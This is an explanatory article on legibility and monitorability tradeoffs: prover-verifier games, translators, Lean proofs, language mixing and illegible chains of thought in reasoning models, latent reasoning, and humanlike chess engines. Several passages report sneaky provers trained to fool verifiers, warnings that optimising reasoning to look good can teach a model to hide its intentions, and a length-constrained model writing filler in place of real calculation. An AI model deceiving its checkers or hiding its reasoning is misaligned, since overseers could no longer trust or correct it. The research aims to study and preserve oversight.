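Larger verifiers within the working range resisted attack better. The researchers trained new sneaky provers, separate from the helpful one, with three different rewards. After the first round, none of the three could fool a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute within 8,000 training steps. Two could still fool a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute until the fourth round. These attacks test soundness only in part, because soundness covers every possible prover of the same family.

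Some of the evidence about people is weak. In an earlier pilot study, ten contractors had a minute for each solution and saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have changed their accuracy. The pilot supplied all the human data on three points:

- The provers trained against a verifier of equal size were hard to read.
- People caught fewer sneaky solutions from later rounds than from earlier ones.
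- A simpler method, which rewards the prover only for a high score from the verifier, did not significantly help people judge its solutions.

The main finding, that the helpful prover stayed legible while it improved, comes from the larger study and does not depend on the pilot.

A strong model's working isn't automatically easy for weaker models to follow. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) tested this without any new training by giving weaker models longer and longer opening parts of a stronger model's working and measuring how accurately they answered. The leading open models did relatively poorly on this test, which covered 84,396 pieces of working from 12 models on competition maths, science questions and law-school admission tests.

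### What the game needs in order to work

The game needs problems with known answers, because the reward depends on whether the prover got the answer right. Such problems are easy to find in school maths and much harder to find where experts disagree. The game also needs reasons that people can put into words. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of faces, which people recognise easily without being able to explain how.

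Checking a solution against a known answer can also miss faulty reasoning. The program that marked the prover's work compared only the final number with the recorded one, so a solution with faulty steps and the right final number counted as correct. This seldom matters on easy problems, but *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that it matters more as problems get longer. Its models were trained only on valid solutions to artificial school-maths problems, yet 0.5% of their correct answers to problems with 15 operations came with invalid working. The share was 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23, and training for twice as long made no difference. A checkability game on long problems would therefore teach the verifier to approve many bad arguments, unless something also checked the steps.

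The experiment also tested only models from 2024 on one set of fairly easy problems, so we can't assume the same 20-point loss on other tasks.

### Solving first and explaining afterwards

The prover in this game has to find the answer and explain it in the same text. Kirchner and colleagues thought this might have lowered its accuracy, which would mean they overestimated the loss. They proposed letting one model solve the problem without having to be legible and training another to turn the result into a legible justification.

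Kim and Lee built such a system. They train a solver only to get the right answer, then freeze it. A translator rewrites the solver's working for a weaker verifier. As in the original game, the translator has two roles, but a "faithful" role replaces the helpful one and must keep the solver's answer, right or wrong. The sneaky translator receives the correct answer so that it can be sure to argue for a wrong one.

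Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model from 2023, for the solver and translator, and a smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B, for the verifier. They trained on 16,000 problems and tested on 1,024 others.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the original game | 22.3% |

The translated version solves one fewer problem in the test set than the solver. Accuracy had little room to fall further, since the translator is rewarded for repeating the solver's answer and did so 99.8% of the time. Translation does take more computing, because the system writes two texts where the solver wrote one. Both texts have the same maximum length, so translation might as much as double the amount of writing.

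The 22.3% is poor evidence about the size of the legibility tax. Kim and Lee's version of the original game differs from Kirchner and colleagues' in its models, prompts, training algorithm and reward. They also stopped it after four rounds, when the sneaky prover could no longer catch up, but trained the translator for eight. Their prover also could not reason before writing its proof, which Kim and Lee acknowledge could be another main cause of the loss, besides the combination of two goals. A better test would let the original prover reason privately before writing its solution.

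They also ran no study with people, so the result shows that accuracy survived translation but not that anybody found the translations easier to check. One of their examples gives a reason to doubt that people would. A librarian lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the problem is to find the total. By the eighth round, the faithful translator worked out 42 and 126 and wrote "Answer: 168" without showing the addition. The sneaky translator wrote almost the same two steps and gave the answer as 126. The faithful solution is shorter than it was in the first round, but it omits the addition, which is the only step that would distinguish it from the wrong solution.

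The verifier's size may be part of the problem. It has about a fifth as many parameters as the translator, while the verifiers that worked for Kirchner and colleagues had at most about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. Parameters and compute aren't directly comparable, but if the verifier can do the last sum itself, training puts little pressure on the translator to write it down. Kim and Lee tried a verifier a third of the size and saw only limited improvements in legibility.

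### What translation leaves open

The solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems, so the translator had to write up a wrong answer for each of these. The theory allows for this, because a sound verifier would reject the answer however well the translator wrote. Real verifiers make mistakes, so the translator's training matters. Kim and Lee made the reward negative for a convincing translation of a wrong answer, but an unconvincing one always earns −2. With four attempts per problem, the scaled score for convincingness can't exceed about 1.7, so the translator still loses less by making a wrong answer fairly convincing.

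"Faithful" also has a narrower meaning here than it did for Jacovi and Goldberg. The translation must end with the solver's answer, but it can use any reasoning to get there. The solver might have matched the problem to a similar one from its training, and the translator might then write a neat derivation that played no part in producing the answer.

A solution to a maths problem may not need to show how the model found the answer, because the answer is right if each step follows from the one before. An explanation needs to show the model's actual reasoning when people read it to find out why the model acted. A bank customer who asks why a model refused her a loan would not learn the reason from a sound argument that the model never used.

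Kirchner and colleagues warn that training a model's reasoning to look good may teach the model to hide its intentions. If developers train only the translation, they leave the solver's original reasoning unchanged, and people can still search it for signs of trouble. That reasoning may be hard to read, though, as the baseline's solutions were.

### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematicians can replace the weaker model with a program that follows fixed rules. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft Research in 2013, is a language for writing proofs that such a program can check. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes why mathematicians wanted such tools. Thomas Hales used hundreds of pages of argument and long computer calculations to prove a conjecture about the densest way to pack spheres. The referees could not certify the whole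 proof after years of review, so he looked for a way to have a computer check it.

Unlike a trained verifier, a formal proof checker isn't affected by persuasive writing and doesn't need a list of known answers, so it can check a proof of a theorem that nobody has proved before. People still have to make sure that the formal statement of the theorem means what they think it means.

Checking ordinary written proofs takes experts. In 2025 an OpenAI model wrote proofs for five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and three former winners graded them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. That is manageable for six problems, but for research problems, OpenAI acknowledges in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review, and few people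 may be qualified to do it.

OpenAI now uses the same order as Kim and Lee. In OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, a model found the arguments, people used the same model to write them up, and the model then produced a Lean proof of each. OpenAI said finding all ten solutions cost about $2,000 but gave no figure for the formal proofs. All ten results have a Lean proof, but OpenAI selected them for publication, so we can't tell from them how often the model fails to produce one.

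In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 math manuscripts in 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. They came from an evaluation in which an unreleased model tried about 4,000 problems. Every family had a written argument, but only about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

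A rule that allowed only machine-checked results would therefore have held back more than half of them at the time. This overstates the lasting loss, since OpenAI plans to add more formal proofs. The 42% figure also doesn't separate results that the model failed to formalise from results that it hadn't yet attempted. Some of the results that such a rule would have held back were also unsound. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after someone found a sign error in a written proof, and it revised 14 others.

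### Verified before anyone understands it

A formal proof can also differ from the argument that people read. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The Lean proof then supports the theorem but not the paper, so mathematicians have to check the paper themselves. Kim and Lee's translator left the same problem, but for numerical answers.

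Whether the certificate is enough depends on what someone wants from the theorem. One of OpenAI's ten results in August concerns how hard it is to approximate the closest vector problem, a question about grids of points that is related to codes meant to withstand quantum computers. A cryptographer who only needs to know that the result is true can rely on the Lean certificate, but a mathematician who wants to use the idea on another problem has to understand the argument.

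Many mathematicians think that this understanding is the purpose of their work. The Indian Express reports that Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, said in an October lecture that solving problems is only a means to broader ends, and that blindly optimising AI for it is now harming mathematics. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), nine researchers whose advice OpenAI drew on for the October release, formed out of concern for "deep human understanding of mathematics". According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), the group described the release as the start of a process, because people still need time to understand the results and connect them with what they already know.

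Hindustan Times describes the recent papers from AI companies as almost impenetrable to people. Better writing would help, and people edited one of the October papers to make it more readable. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promises better exposition in future releases. The company also says it will pay for workshops and conferences on the major results, which leaves much of the work of understanding them to mathematicians.

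## Do reasoning models lose accuracy when their working must stay readable?

Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained to write long chains of thought, sometimes many pages. A model can use this text to reach its answer, so requiring that people be able to follow it may rule out words or shortcuts that help. A finished proof is easier to make readable, because the model can tidy it up without changing how it found the proof.

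### Why training leaves the wording free

Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The program gives a fixed reward if the final answer is right and nothing if it is wrong. The reward doesn't depend on the steps in between.

Suppose a model makes five attempts at a problem and gets two right. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the average reward is 0.4. A simplified version of a common training method subtracts this average from each reward, so each right attempt counts as +0.6 and each wrong one as −0.4. The method then makes every word in the right attempts a little more likely and every word in the wrong ones a little less likely, because it has no way to identify which words mattered. If one of the right attempts switched from Chinese to English halfway through, that switch becomes more likely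 too.

Earlier stages of training discourage models from mixing languages. Developers train the model on good answers, nearly all of them in a single language, and then reward it for answers that people prefer. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) compared models that had been through different stages of training. They gave each model the Chinese version of MATH500, a set of 500 school and early university maths problems, and counted how often the working switched between Chinese and English, ignoring formulas.

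| Model | Training | Problems on which the working switched language |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Predicting text | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Also good examples and people's preferences | 8.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Also reinforcement learning on answers | 77.4% |
| QwQ-32B (a later version) | Also reinforcement learning on answers | 29.2% |

These models switched less than 1% of the time on the English versions of the problems, so English seems to be their default language. Li and colleagues also examined saved copies of a small model from successive points in its reinforcement learning and found that switching grew more common as training went on. Among attempts at the same problem, those that mixed languages were right more often, which would explain why the reward encouraged mixing. They call the finding preliminary because the models they compared differed in more than one stage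 of training. They also suspect that the developers of QwQ-32B added a rule against mixing, which might account for the drop from 77.4% to 29.2%.

### Forcing the model to keep to one language

Mixing languages does not seem to be only an accident of training, because preventing it made QwQ-32B-Preview less accurate. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and picks one. Li and colleagues removed all the English tokens from the choice, so the model had to continue in Chinese. Its accuracy on the Chinese version of MATH500 fell by 5.6 percentage points, or 28 of the 500 problems. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0017).

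English may help a model reason in Chinese because some English terms are less ambiguous and use fewer tokens. In one piece of Chinese working, the model used the English word "undefined" for a division by zero. One Chinese alternative can also mean "meaningless" in the everyday sense, another can mean "not yet defined", and each takes two tokens instead of one. In other cases the model switched entirely to English when it was stuck, though it often still failed to solve the problem.

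The same rule helped on Gaokao Cloze, a set of fill-in questions from China's university entrance exam, where the model did better when it had to write in Chinese. Li and colleagues think it had learned this kind of problem mainly from Chinese text but still switched to English out of habit. They then trained a small network to predict, from the model's hidden representation, whether a particular switch would help or hurt, and used it to allow or block switches. Compared with letting the model write freely, this raised accuracy by 1.62 points on MATH500 and 2.92 points on Gaokao Cloze. The gains varied by 1.01 and 2.12 points between random splits of the problems, so they may be smaller than they look.

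The 5.6-point loss may overstate how much accuracy a model must lose to keep its working readable. QwQ-32B-Preview was never trained under the restriction, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the hard block may itself lower performance.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained a model under such a requirement. Its researchers had noticed that an early model, R1-Zero, mixed languages, so they gave its successor, R1, an extra reward for keeping its working in one language. They reported that this slightly lowered performance. This is fairer evidence than the hard block, because the model had a chance to adapt during training.

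It is unclear how much the reward reduced language mixing, though. When Li and colleagues tested both models on the Chinese problems, R1 switched language on 27.1% of them and R1-Zero on only 10.9%, the opposite of what DeepSeek had described. They suspect this is because they had the models always pick the most likely token. If R1 still mixed languages on about a quarter of problems despite the reward, the reward's small effect on performance is weak evidence about the effect of a rule that removes mixing completely. Another team found that mixing harmed a smaller model's reasoning, but they tested it on only one set of logic puzzles.

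Language mixing also hurts readability less than these figures suggest. On the Chinese problems, only about 4% of QwQ-32B-Preview's tokens were in English. A Chinese engineer who knows some English could follow nearly all of the working, and a program could translate the rest after the model had finished, without changing the answer.

### Working in the user's language

Readability is a bigger problem for people who speak neither English nor Chinese, such as a Thai student trying to check a model's solution to a physics problem when the working is in English. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six open reasoning models on 370 questions in 11 languages, ranging from primary-school maths (MGSM) to a hard American school competition (AIME) and graduate-level science (GPQA).

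The models often didn't think in the language they were asked to use. When one of them was asked to think in French about the competition problems, it nearly always thought in English, whatever the language of the question. The researchers then began the working themselves with a sentence in the chosen language, written as if by the model, saying that it would think in that language. The model tended to continue in that language. The table gives averages over all 11 languages for the two largest models.

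| Model and test | Thinks in the right language: instruction only | With the opening sentence | Accuracy: instruction only | With the opening sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled 32B, competition maths | 46.3% | 97.9% | 25.5% | 17.0% |
| R1-distilled 32B, science | 42.3% | 96.6% | 40.3% | 33.4% |
| R1-distilled 32B, school maths | 94.0% | 98.8% | 70.2% | 71.7% |
| Skywork-OR1 32B, competition maths | 32.9% | 95.8% | 44.8% | 29.6% |
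| Skywork-OR1 32B, science | 32.8% | 94.7% | 53.6% | 39.8% |
| Skywork-OR1 32B, school maths | 83.1% | 98.6% | 75.4% | 71.9% |

On competition maths, both models gave about a third fewer correct answers. On school maths the change was small, and one model improved slightly.

The models reasoned well in English and Chinese, the two most common languages in their training data, and worse in the others. Even when the question was in another language, thinking in English gave the highest accuracy. So the loss seems to come mostly from too little training in other languages, and English speakers can read the working with no loss of accuracy.

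A language model translated the questions, and bad translations would lower the scores. They don't explain the gap, though, because the models answered the same translated questions in both conditions.

Qi and colleagues then tried to fix the problem by training the 7B R1-distilled model on 100 worked solutions in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. The model then reasoned in Thai or Telugu nearly every time and in Japanese about 80% of the time, but it was less accurate than before. Training on 250 solutions recovered only a little of the lost accuracy. A few hundred examples is very little training, and they suggest trying reinforcement learning next.

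Ye, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *x1*, trained models to pick the best thinking language for each question. They had each model translate its own working on 200 questions into 30 languages and trained it on the translations, so it could think in any of them on request. The model then worked through maths problems and questions about local customs in English and in another language. The researchers kept the working that led to the better answer and trained the model to choose the language itself.

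Three Qwen3 models gained 0.5 to 1.1 points on school maths and 0.7 to 4.4 points on questions about food customs. Before the second stage of training, the smallest model solved some of the school maths questions only when it thought in a language other than English. These made up 3% to 9% of the questions, depending on the language. Ye and colleagues also found that thinking in a culture's own language helped the models recall facts about that culture.

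These gains don't show how much training can reduce the loss that Qi and colleagues measured, because an x1 model can think in English about a Thai student's question. As far as these experiments go, training in the user's language has closed little of the gap on hard problems. When asked to do its working in Swahili, the smallest x1 model did so 99.6% of the time, but it then answered only 24% of Swahili questions in Swahili.

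The Thai student might do better with a model that reasons in English and then translates its working. Kim and Lee's system did much the same, with almost no loss of accuracy.

### Working that nobody can read

Translating a model's working doesn't help if the text makes no sense in any language. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose tested 14 models, ten of them reasoning models, on GPQA questions with the multiple-choice options removed to make them harder. The language model GPT-4o graded the working for illegibility, with higher scores for text that is harder to follow.

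Every reasoning model except the six from Anthropic's Claude family sometimes wrote illegible working, although the final answers were always readable. The working usually started clear and got worse. On a chemistry question about how many products a reaction could have, R1 began in fluent English. Later it wrote "benz Sibelius" where it presumably meant benzyne, a molecule in the reaction, and by the end it strung together unrelated words in several languages before giving the answer, 2.

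Jose blamed reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1, almost never wrote this way. Illegible working was also more common on harder questions. He offered three possible explanations:

- Unstable training had damaged the models, and the odd text did nothing.
- The odd text carried no reasoning, but training had made the model depend on it, perhaps as a trigger for calculations that happen out of sight.
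- The models had found a private code that was more efficient than ordinary language.

If the last explanation were right, a developer who insisted on readable working would be giving up a better way to reason.

### The rerun

R1 is an open model, so many companies run copies of it. Jose had sent his questions through a service that forwards them to these companies, and Targon's copy had answered them. A writer known as nostalgebraist had used R1 a lot and rarely seen anything like Jose's examples, except from badly configured copies, which tended to lapse into what the writer called "token soup". For *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist reran Jose's code on a copy run by another company, Novita.

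| | Original run (Targon) | Rerun (Novita) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.30 | 2.28 |
| Working that scored 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Wrong answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

None of the working from Novita's copy scored above 5. Both companies seem to have run R1 compressed to the same level, so compression probably doesn't explain the difference.

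The 3.9-point rise in correct answers could easily be luck, since the original run had only about 300 answers. The 11.5-point fall in wrong answers is less likely to be chance. In the original run, 42 of the 60 answers with the most illegible working were wrong. On the questions where Targon's copy had been most illegible, it was wrong 78% of the time, compared with 48% for Novita's copy. Some of that improvement would have happened anyway, because nostalgebraist chose those questions for how badly the first run had gone. But Novita's copy of R1 was both more accurate and more readable, which suggests that a fault in Targon's set-up produced most of the gibberish. Nobody can check this against DeepSeek's own service, because it no longer offers R1.

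Jose found the rerun "pretty convincing" and accepted that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He had relied on companies' labels for their copies of R1, and said he should have first tested how capable each copy was. He thought his Qwen results depended less on who ran the models, but he wasn't confident.

The rerun doesn't explain every case. OpenAI's o3 also drifts into strange text, with long runs of words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "illusions", and nostalgebraist has seen this too. Badly configured copies can't be the cause of o3's strange text, because OpenAI runs o3 itself.

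### Does the unreadable text help the model?

Jose also ran two experiments on whether the illegible parts are useful, using QwQ, a Qwen model. In the first, he ended the working where it became illegible and made the model answer at once. Accuracy dropped by 53% according to the paper's abstract, while the post announcing the paper gives 36% more wrong answers. Both figures can describe the same result, because the first is relative to the number of right answers and the second to the number of wrong ones. For example, if the model got 40 of every 100 answers right with its full working, a loss of 21 percentage points would cut accuracy by about 53% and raise the number of wrong answers by 35%. Jose also had a category for partly correct answers, so the real totals may be different.

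The drop has a simpler explanation than a private code, which is that cutting the text also removes readable working. One commenter imagined a model adding 43, 29, 86 and 12. It writes that 43 + 29 is 72, then starts to scatter the word "marinade" through its working, but still writes 158 and 170 in between. Cutting the text at the first "marinade" removes those last two sums, so the model gets the answer wrong even though "marinade" did nothing. Jose repeated the test with much smaller pieces of text, in case he had been discarding readable parts, and got similar results. But that doesn't answer the objection, because he still discarded everything after the cut.

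The model may also have been confused by the sudden stop. Caleb Biddulph, who had earlier proposed that some reasoning text is a useless leftover from training, described a model for judging loan applications whose accuracy fell from 99.5% to 81.3% when it had to answer immediately. Biddulph thinks the model had the information it needed and did worse only because the situation was unfamiliar.

Jose's second experiment avoids this problem by leaving the working unchanged. He sampled 100 QwQ answers to each question and checked whether the legible attempts were right more or less often than the illegible ones. Comparing attempts at the same question matters because hard questions lead to both illegible working and wrong answers. Legible attempts did better on some questions and worse on others, and the average correlation between legibility and correctness was 0.061, where 0 means no relationship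 and 1 a perfect one. If QwQ had found a more powerful way to reason, its illegible attempts should have been right more often.

Another commenter gave QwQ complete pieces of its own working and measured how often it then answered correctly. Less legible working led to more right answers, but the effect disappeared after the commenter controlled for its length. The commenter also found that different grading models gave inconsistent scores and might mark sensible Chinese text as illegible. If so, some of what looks like gibberish in these studies may be ordinary language mixing.

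Together, the experiments suggest that the later part of the working is useful, but not because it is strange. A fairer test would remove the nonsense and then train the model on what is left. Biddulph suggested replacing the nonsense with dots, in case the model only needed the extra time. Another commenter gave 90% odds that accuracy would fall by no more than 3%. Jose expected a bigger drop for models as hard to read as o3, because even capable language models struggle to pick out which words matter. When he asked a Claude model to explain one of R1's passages, it replied only that it was confused. Jose planned a test of this kind but never ran it, so the closest evidence is earlier work he mentions, in which training on paraphrased working lowered performance by about 3% to 4%.

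For *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* (2026), researchers deliberately induced gibberish in two small R1-distilled models by training them on maths problems at a high temperature, which makes a model pick unlikely tokens more often. At a temperature of 1.5, with a bonus for variety, the models wrote more and more nonsense during training, while their accuracy on school maths held steady or improved. At 1.3 they wrote little or no nonsense. In a problem about saving up for a phone, one model surrounded its sums with scraps of Thai, Korean and computer code, but the sums ($800 − $240 = $560, and $560 ÷ $80 = 7 weeks) were readable. The researchers think the models had learned to ignore the nonsense.

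The paper acknowledges that training at high temperature is unrealistic, and its models were tiny by current standards, at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Still, the result shows that reinforcement learning can make a model's working much harder to read without any benefit to the model. In such cases, a developer might lose very little by cleaning up the working.

Jose similarly thought that training a model to write legibly probably wouldn't reduce performance much. He pointed to the Claude models, which were among the best available and had readable working, though he said they may have had less of this kind of reinforcement learning than their rivals. Like Kirchner and colleagues, he warned that training the working to look good could make it a worse guide to what the model is really doing, which is what people accept a monitorability tax to learn.

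### Reasoning without words

All of these models reason in text, so the experiments can't show how much a model loses by reasoning in words. Developers could let a model reason in numbers instead, which researchers call latent reasoning.

At each step, an ordinary language model reduces its hidden representation, a list of several thousand numbers, to a single token, and the next step starts from that token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry at most about 17 bits, or the answers to 17 yes-or-no questions. A list of 4,096 numbers, stored with 16 bits each, can hold about 65,000 bits.

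In one form of latent reasoning, the model skips choosing a token and feeds the whole list back in as its next input. It does this for several steps, then returns to words to write the answer. In another form, developers add tokens to the vocabulary that don't stand for any word, and train the model to write one of them in place of a whole phrase of working.

The comparison of 17 bits with 65,000 exaggerates what a model loses by reasoning in words. In most current language models, each step can use numbers that the network computed at earlier steps, as well as the chosen token. This is why Biddulph's dots might help a model, since every extra token gives it another round of computing, whatever the token means. There is also no guarantee that a model can learn to use the extra capacity.

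Latent reasoning can save computing power, raise accuracy, or both, and a careless comparison confuses these benefits. Suppose a developer tests a text version and a latent version of the same model, and each step takes the same amount of computing in both.

| | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons in text | 50% correct | 80% correct |
| Reasons in numbers | 78% correct | 79% correct |

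The latent version at 100 steps has working 90% shorter than the text version at 1,000 steps and is two points less accurate. At 100 steps each, the latent version is 28 points ahead, but at 1,000 steps each, the text version is slightly ahead. Requiring words would therefore greatly lower accuracy for a developer who needs quick answers. It would not lower accuracy for a developer who can use 1,000 steps, although she would need ten times as much computing to get about the same accuracy as the latent version at 100 steps.

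Counting steps isn't always a fair way to compare how much computing models use. Some models run the text through the same layers several times before writing each token, so two models that write equally long answers can use very different amounts of computing.

The text version also needs training to be brief, or it will waste its 100 steps. The team that raised the temperature also tried this, rewarding the model for staying close to a set number of tokens. When some problems had a budget of 10 tokens and others a budget of 500, the 7B model wrote about 270 tokens on the first group and got 86.5% right, compared with 88.8% on the second. It shortened its working with little loss of accuracy, but still far exceeded the 10-token budget.

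With a tighter budget of 50 tokens on every problem, the model eventually stopped calculating and wrote filler sentences of the right length. Asked how many metres ahead the winner of a 200-metre race finished, given a winning time of 18 seconds and a lead of 7 seconds, it wrote that the result was 14 metres without calculating it. The correct answer is 56 metres. In another run, the researchers lowered the budget gradually. The model ended up writing about 180 tokens on average, and its accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%.

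The team had hoped that pressure to be brief would push the model into a compressed code that worked but that people couldn't read. The model never developed one, and its short working stayed mostly legible. A larger model or a better reward might do better, and the team found its reward hard to use on long runs, so the 33-point drop doesn't show how much accuracy a model must lose when its working is short. It does show that a short text baseline is difficult to train, and a latent system can look better than it is if nobody has put in the effort to train that baseline well.

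A developer who switched to latent reasoning would also lose the easy remedies that work on text. People can translate Chinese working into English and ask a bilingual colleague to check the translation. If a second model put the lists of numbers used in latent reasoning into words, people would have no original text to check those words against.

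## How much strength does a game engine lose when it must play like a person?

A chess engine gives no written reasons for its moves, but a developer can make its play more familiar by requiring it to choose the moves that people would probably choose. Chess is well suited to measuring how much strength an engine loses this way, because every serious player has a numerical rating and websites have recorded more than a billion games between people.

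### Strength and likeness

Chess players have Elo ratings, like those Erickson and colleagues gave to models for tabular data. A player rated d points above an opponent should average 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. With a 100-point lead, that is 0.64 points per game. The winner's rating rises after each game, and it rises more if the opponent was rated higher.

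Ratings from different groups of players aren't directly comparable. In the US Chess Federation, an intermediate player might be rated 1200 and a local champion 2100, according to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), but online ratings run higher. Engines that play only each other have their own scale, so *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) warns against treating an 1800 in one group as equal to an 1800 in another.

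Move-matching accuracy is the share of positions in which the engine's first choice is the move the person played. McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, took games from the website Lichess, where the average rating was 1525, and sorted them into nine groups by the players' ratings, from 1100 to 1900. They left out each player's first five moves, which people often memorise, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. About 500,000 positions remained in each group. A chess position offers more than 30 legal moves on average, so random guessing would match the person's move in about 3% of positions. No engine could match every move, because two people with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position.

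### A weakened engine is not a humanlike one

Websites usually make a chess engine beatable by limiting how many moves ahead it can look. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested 15 versions of Stockfish, a leading engine, each with a different limit, and found that they matched human moves only 33% to 41% of the time. The version that looked furthest ahead best predicted even weak players' moves, although it played far better than they did. Weakening Stockfish therefore made it lose more games without making its mistakes resemble a beginner's.

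*AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (2025) compared Stockfish, weakened by limiting its search, with people of about the same estimated strength and found that its games still had more tension than theirs. The comparison is rough, because nobody knows exactly what human rating a given search limit corresponds to.

Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, predicted human moves better than Stockfish did. Its strongest version matched 46% of moves, but no version was much better at predicting players of one rating than players of another.

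McIlroy-Young and colleagues then built Maia, which uses the same kind of neural network as Leela but learned from human games. There are nine Maia models, one for each rating group, each trained on 12 million games to predict the person's next move, whether or not the move was good. Maia plays the move its network rates most likely, given the position and the last few moves, without searching through possible continuations. The models' best accuracies in predicting human moves ranged from 50.8% to 52.9%, and each model did best on players rated close to those it had learned from.

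The most accurate Maia matched human moves about seven percentage points more often than the strongest Leela, or roughly three more moves in a 40-move game. Move-matching is therefore a coarse scale, on which a superhuman engine and an imitation of a 1900-rated amateur differ by only seven points.

*Modeling the Centaur* (2024) reports that Maia shares the human tendency to play captures and checks over quieter moves.

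Maia, which imitates human chess players, is weaker than some of the people it imitates. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) looked up the Maia models' ratings on Lichess. The weakest models played better than their targets, because a network that picks the most common move avoids mistakes that few other players share. The model that imitates players rated 1900 to 1999 played below their level in all but the fastest games. Strong players calculate several moves ahead, and a network that only recognises positions can't copy that calculation well.

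### Search that stays close to people

Jacob and colleagues gave the human model a limited ability to calculate. Their program starts with the human model's probability for each move, τ, and uses search to estimate each move's value, Q. It then chooses its own probabilities, π, to maximise

average value − λ × (distance between π and τ).

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as the program favours moves that people rarely play. The solution is

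π(move) ∝ τ(move) × exp(Q(move)/λ).

Suppose a player has three candidate moves. A is the natural move, B is slightly less common and slightly better, and C is the best but few people would consider it. The table uses invented numbers to show how often the program would play each one.

| | A | B | C | Average chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning after the move | 50% | 55% | 60% | |
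| How often people play it | 60% | 35% | 5% | 52.3% |
| Program with λ = 1 | 59% | 36% | 5% | 52.3% |
| Program with λ = 0.05 | 31% | 50% | 19% | 54.4% |
| Program with λ = 0.02 | 5% | 35% | 60% | 57.8% |

At λ = 1 the program plays almost exactly like a person, and at λ = 0.02 it usually plays the strongest move. In between, it tends to play B, which is stronger than the natural move but still one that many people would play.

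In chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues got nearly the same effect from ordinary tree search, using the human model to steer the program towards some continuations. The constant c_puct takes the place of λ, and a large value keeps the program close to the human model. This search measures distance from the human model slightly differently, so the formula above describes it only approximately.

The researchers tested several values of c_puct, with 50 simulated continuations per move. The chess program used the Maia model for 1900-rated players, and the Go program used a network they had trained on about 73,000 professional games. They counted how often each program matched human moves and had it play 1,000 games against its own network without search.

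| c_puct | Chess: moves matched | Chess: score against the network alone | Go: moves matched | Go: score against the network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | 50% | 57.8% | 50% |
| 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

As c_puct falls from 10 to 2, the program becomes both stronger and more humanlike. Below 2, it keeps getting stronger but becomes less humanlike. This turning point comes at a higher c_puct when the program imitates weaker players. For players rated 1100, the best setting was 5, and it improved accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for players rated 1900.

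Search probably improves prediction because people search too. The gain for 1900-rated players was 0.8 points in the fastest games and about 2 points in the slowest, where players had more time to calculate.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues had found the opposite, that adding search to Maia lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 points. Jacob and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier experiments' use of an ordinary engine's parameters. Their own results, with retuned search, suggest that a program can look ahead without giving up humanlike play.

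### How far below an unrestricted engine?

The table allows a rough estimate of how much strength a program gains when c_puct is lowered from 2 to 0.5. In chess, its score against the network alone rises from 88.0% to 94.4%, which corresponds to a lead of about 490 rating points instead of about 350. The change therefore adds roughly 140 rating points and lowers move-matching by 1.9 percentage points. In Go, it adds about 230 rating points and lowers move-matching by 1.4 percentage points. These estimates assume that a program's lead over its own network carries over to other opponents.

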